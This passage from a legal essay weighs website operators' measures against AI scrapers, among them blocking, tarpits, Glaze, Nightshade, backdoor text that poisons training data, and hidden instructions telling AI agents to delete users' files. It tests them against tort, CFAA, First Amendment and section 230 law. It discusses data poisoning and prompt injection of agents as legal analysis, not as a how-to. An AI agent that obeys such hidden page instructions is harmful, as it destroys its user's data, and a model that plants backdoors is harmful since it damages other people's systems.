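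Robots.txt is therefore better evidence of what the operator wanted than of wrongdoing by the developer, at least in the United States. Even when a scraper clearly breaks the law, that only entitles the operator to sue for compensation or a court order. Whether the operator may also retaliate is a separate question, which courts have answered in cases about much cruder traps.

### Spring guns and dog traps

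The defendants in *Katko v. Briney* (1971) were an Iowa couple who owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had broken into repeatedly over about ten years. They boarded up windows and put up "no trespassing" signs. Edward Briney later tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. He aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower right leg. Briney said he had been "mad and tired of being tormented" but hadn't meant to injure anyone.

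The jury awarded Katko $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld both. It ruled that owners can't use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property. Katko's guilty plea to theft didn't defeat his claim. Likewise, a developer whose scraper broke the law would not lose all protection from the operator's response.

However, a backdoor should not be treated like the shotgun that destroyed part of Katko's leg, because a spoiled model is usually only a financial loss. The law allows people more freedom when their defences endanger property rather than people, as two old English cases about dogs illustrate.

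In *Jordin v Crump* (1841), a dog chased a rabbit off a footpath and ran onto a spike the landowner had set in his wood. The dog's owner lost, partly because there were notices about the spikes. In *Townsend v Wathen* (1808), by contrast, a landowner baited his traps with strong-smelling meat, which lured his neighbours' dogs from outside his land. He had to pay for the dogs because the court saw little difference between drawing an animal into a trap by its instincts and putting it there by hand.

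A tarpit in a directory that robots.txt disallows looks more like the spikes, since a crawler that obeys the file never reaches it. Backdoor text resembles the meat, because its author designs it to pass a developer's filters. The resemblance would be even closer if the operator also linked to the pages from popular sites so that more scrapers found them.

American law has a similar rule for unattended devices. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a device that protects property must not create a substantial risk of death or serious injury. Its use must also be reasonable, and the device must either be customary or come with reasonable efforts to warn likely intruders. CAPTCHAs and blocks are customary on the web, and tarpits have some history as a defence against spammers. Planting backdoors in other people's software is not customary.

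Atkinson quotes a passage of the Restatement that may encourage website owners. Under it, an owner can't sue over harmless interference with a movable object because the owner may already use "reasonable force to protect his possession against even harmless interference". The harm requirement that defeated Intel in *Hamidi* therefore comes with a right of self-help. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions*, another early internet case, the court suggested that companies should try reasonable technical measures before suing.

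Force is normally "reasonable" if it is necessary to stop the interference and roughly proportionate to it. A tarpit occupies a crawler while it is on the site, whereas a backdoor doesn't hinder the crawler, and any damage comes months later in a model. A backdoor might deter future scraping if companies knew about it, but the operator in version B has to keep it secret for it to work. It is therefore punishment, which tort law doesn't let property owners impose on their own authority.

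Proportionality is also a problem for the backdoor. Suppose a crawler adds $200 a month to the operator's hosting bill. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, finding and repairing the backdoor costs the developer $28,000, more than eleven years of those charges. An artist could answer that the real injury is the possible loss of their living to a model that imitates their style. That is a serious grievance, but it concerns competition and copyright, and the privilege to defend an object from interference doesn't obviously extend to either.

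Criminal statutes may not recognize self-help at all. The CFAA exempts authorized law enforcement and intelligence work, but has no exception for victims who retaliate. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let hacking victims take limited action on an attacker's computer, but not destroy another person's data. Neither bill passed.

### False entries in maps and directories

Publishers of reference works have long used a gentler trap to catch copiers, planting false entries such as a nonexistent street on a map or an invented name in a directory. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a Kansas phone company had put fictitious listings in its directory, and four of them turned up in a rival's. This proved that the rival had copied, but the Supreme Court ruled that the copying didn't infringe copyright because an alphabetical list of names and numbers isn't original enough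 to be protected.

Google did something similar in December 2010, when it suspected Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of using its results. Google attached irrelevant pages to about 100 meaningless search terms and soon found several of the same pairings on Bing. The test could have misled very few people, because hardly anyone would have searched for those terms.

Website operators could place a unique invented phrase on a page and later check whether an AI developer's model can complete it. If it can, that would be useful evidence in a copyright case. Iocaine uses marked links for a related purpose, to identify crawlers. These traps give the operator information without affecting the copier's product, apart from one trivial error.

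False entries planted to detect copying offer little precedent for poisoning, which is meant to cause errors. Even a detection trap can do harm if people rely on it. A false street on a map may delay a driver by a few minutes, but a false dose in a medical directory could injure a patient, and having meant only to catch copyists would be a poor defence.

### Where blocking, tarpits and backdoors fall

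Labels such as "novel legal self-help technique", the lawyer Jonathan Bick's term for AI poisoning, can mislead because a court would look at what a particular measure does. Fordham IPLJ's *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI* more usefully distinguishes Glaze, which it treats as defensive, from the more aggressive Nightshade. The table applies that distinction to the other measures. Its assessments are predictions, since no court has ruled on most of these measures.

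| Measure | Effect on the scraper's owner | Likely view of a self-help defence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Gets no pages | Strong |
| Planted false entry | The operator may detect copying | Strong, if nobody is likely to rely on the entry |
| Glaze | Can't learn one artist's style | Good |
| Tarpit | Wastes computing | Good if limited to scrapers that ignore requests to leave |
| Nightshade | The model may learn false associations | Doubtful |
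| Backdoor text | Hidden fault that appears later | Very weak |
| Instructions to delete files | An agent's user loses data | Very weak |

Even blocking scrapers has led to litigation. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's access to public profiles, partly because the blocking threatened hiQ's contracts with its customers. The operator of an ordinary website has little reason to worry, since few scraping companies depend on one site the way hiQ depended on LinkedIn.

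Whether a tarpit is necessary depends on whether blocking works. Cloudflare has offered a one-click option to block AI crawlers since September 2024, and Atkinson reports that more than a million customers have chosen it. A developer would ask why the operator didn't do the same. The operator might reply that some crawlers come back in disguise when a site blocks them, as Nagy said happened to him. Server logs showing failed attempts to block a crawler would make that reply much more convincing, but they would not justify a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't keep the crawler out.

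### When the trap catches someone else

A trap can harm people it wasn't meant for. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a gardener who had lost valuable tulips to a thief set a spring gun in his walled garden. He posted no warning because he hoped to catch the thief. The gun instead injured a young man who had climbed in to retrieve a neighbour's peahen, and the gardener had to compensate him. Website operators who don't disclose their traps, so that scrapers will fall into them, are taking the same approach.

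A person who uses reasonable force against a wrongdoer and accidentally harms a bystander is usually liable only if they were careless. That rule should protect an operator whose tarpit briefly delays a university's research crawler, particularly if the site lets well-behaved crawlers through. It wouldn't protect someone who planted a backdoor, because that measure was excessive even against its intended target.

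The operator can't use self-protection as a defense against the university that trained its medical model on a public dataset, because the university never visited the website. The university would still have to prove every element of its claim.

Version C is worse for the operator because the person who loses files asked an AI agent to read a public page, which is much like opening it in a browser. Some of these people may use an agent because they can't see the screen. Screen-reading software might also read the hidden instructions aloud to other visitors. The operator could argue that agents are scrapers too, but an agent that fetches one page at its user's request takes no more than a human visitor would.

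### Is a poisoned page speech?

Under the First Amendment, courts start with a strong presumption in favour of people who publish words on their own websites. The amendment limits private lawsuits as well as prosecutions, because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages for speech. The words do not have to make sense to be protected. The Supreme Court has cited Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" as an obvious example of protected expression.

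That helps an artist who fills a page with nonsense as a protest, but the argument is weaker for a tarpit. A program writes the tarpit's pages, the server may show them only to crawlers, and the operator hopes no human will read them. A judge might doubt that anyone is communicating anything. The protest could still be expressive, especially if the operator explains it on a page that people read.

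In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers advertised it as a system of signals to follow exactly. They argued that a rule requiring them to register with the government violated the First Amendment. The court disagreed because the signals were meant to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". It compared them to a spoken command that starts or stops a machine.

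The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the court considered a magazine that had posted a program for removing copy protection from DVDs. It held that computer code is speech, since programmers can read it and learn from it. But code also has a function, because a computer can carry it out at once, while a recipe produces nothing until a person decides to follow it. The court upheld an order against posting the program because the order targeted that function rather than any idea the code expressed. Such an order has to serve a substantial public interest and can't burden much more speech than necessary.

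Hidden instructions to an AI agent are written like a recipe but work more like computer code. An operator who writes "delete the user's files" in invisible text isn't trying to persuade anyone and doesn't expect a human to think about the sentence before the agent acts on it. Under *Vartuli* and *Corley*, writing the instruction in plain English shouldn't make much difference to its free-speech protection.

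The operator can reasonably reply that agents don't follow such instructions mechanically. Commercial models rarely followed them in the experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, which makes the text look more like a suggestion. But the customers in *Vartuli* could also ignore the trading signals, and the court considered how the sellers meant customers to use them. An operator who wanted the agent to follow the instructions is in a similar position. Free speech protection should be stronger for a researcher who publishes the same sentence visibly in an article about attacks, because that page is meant for people to read.

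Version B fits neither case exactly, because its text contains no commands. Still, a CFAA prosecution would concern the fault the pages caused in a computer, whatever opinions they expressed. A rule against deliberately damaging computers applies whether someone uses a virus, a hammer or written text, so a court would probably uphold it if there were good evidence of damage and intent.

Language models learn from the meaning of text, which makes the free speech question harder. If a developer complains that an essay against AI made its model's output hostile to AI companies, the alleged harm comes from the opinion the essay expresses. Holding the author liable would punish that viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost never allows. Courts will need a way to distinguish such essays from text that plants a backdoor, and the most workable test may be whether the text would have any purpose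 if only people read it.

An operator prosecuted in Britain or Germany can't rely on the First Amendment. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights also protects expression, but it allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate, for instance to protect other people's rights.

### False statements

Falsehood alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection. At a public meeting in 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed he had received the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under a federal statute that made the lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the statute 6–3. The justices in the majority disagreed about how strictly to review such laws, but none questioned ordinary laws against fraud or perjury.

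Germain needs no defence for his invented hot-dog championship, because it harmed nobody. Someone whose web page gets the Earth's radius wrong doesn't need one either. If untrue pages were unlawful whenever a model learned from them, a great many website owners would be liable.

*Alvarez* gives less protection to the operator who invented a dangerous vitamin dose for AI assistants to pass on. The operator meant the lie to reach someone who would rely on it, and Dana ended up in hospital. Liability would rest on the injury and the intent to deceive, as it does in fraud. Poison Fountain's faulty code falls in between, because it contains false facts but its makers want it to damage machines. A prosecutor could avoid *Alvarez* by charging them with causing damage rather than lying, although the damage is still unproven.

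### The case for reading the CFAA narrowly

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* examines whether prompt injection violates the CFAA. The answer depends partly on how broadly courts read the statute, and the First Amendment is a reason to read it narrowly. When a statute has two plausible meanings and one would raise serious constitutional doubts, American courts usually choose the other. They also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

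A judge could apply both principles to the damage provision by limiting "information" to things that make a computer do something, and "damage" to technical faults. That would protect satirists, critics and people who get things wrong. It might also protect version B, which contains no instructions for a computer. The judge in the MBTA students' case read "transmission" narrowly, which helped the students and avoided the need to decide the case on constitutional grounds.

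The statute already requires intentional damage, so most innocent publishers face no risk of conviction even without a narrow reading. Reading it too narrowly would also let someone avoid the law by writing an attack in English instead of a programming language. This objection is persuasive for instructions to delete files, but less so for backdoor text, which is far from anything Congress had in mind. A careful judge could reasonably leave backdoor text to Congress.

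### Hosts and section 230

Companies that host other people's poisoned pages have a defence that the pages' writers lack. Under Section 230, a federal law, a provider or user of an online service isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a developer sued Reddit because members of the poisoning group on its site had posted false stories, Reddit would probably win an early dismissal. It would normally be protected even if it had received complaints and left the posts up.

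A host can lose this protection by helping to create the unlawful part of the content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website wasn't immune for requiring its users to disclose characteristics such as sex and sexual orientation, which it then used to match them with housing. A forum that gave its members a template for backdoor text, including a trigger, would face a similar objection.

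An operator who writes the 300 pages can't use section 230, because it covers only content that someone else provided. One who relays Poison Fountain's stream can argue that section 230 applies, because Poison Fountain wrote the text and supplied it for others to publish. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit protected a newsletter editor who chose to publish someone else's email, provided he could reasonably believe the sender had meant it for publication. The developer would answer that it is suing the operator for deliberately sending something harmful to its computers, not as a publisher. In any case, section 230 doesn't restrict federal criminal prosecutions.
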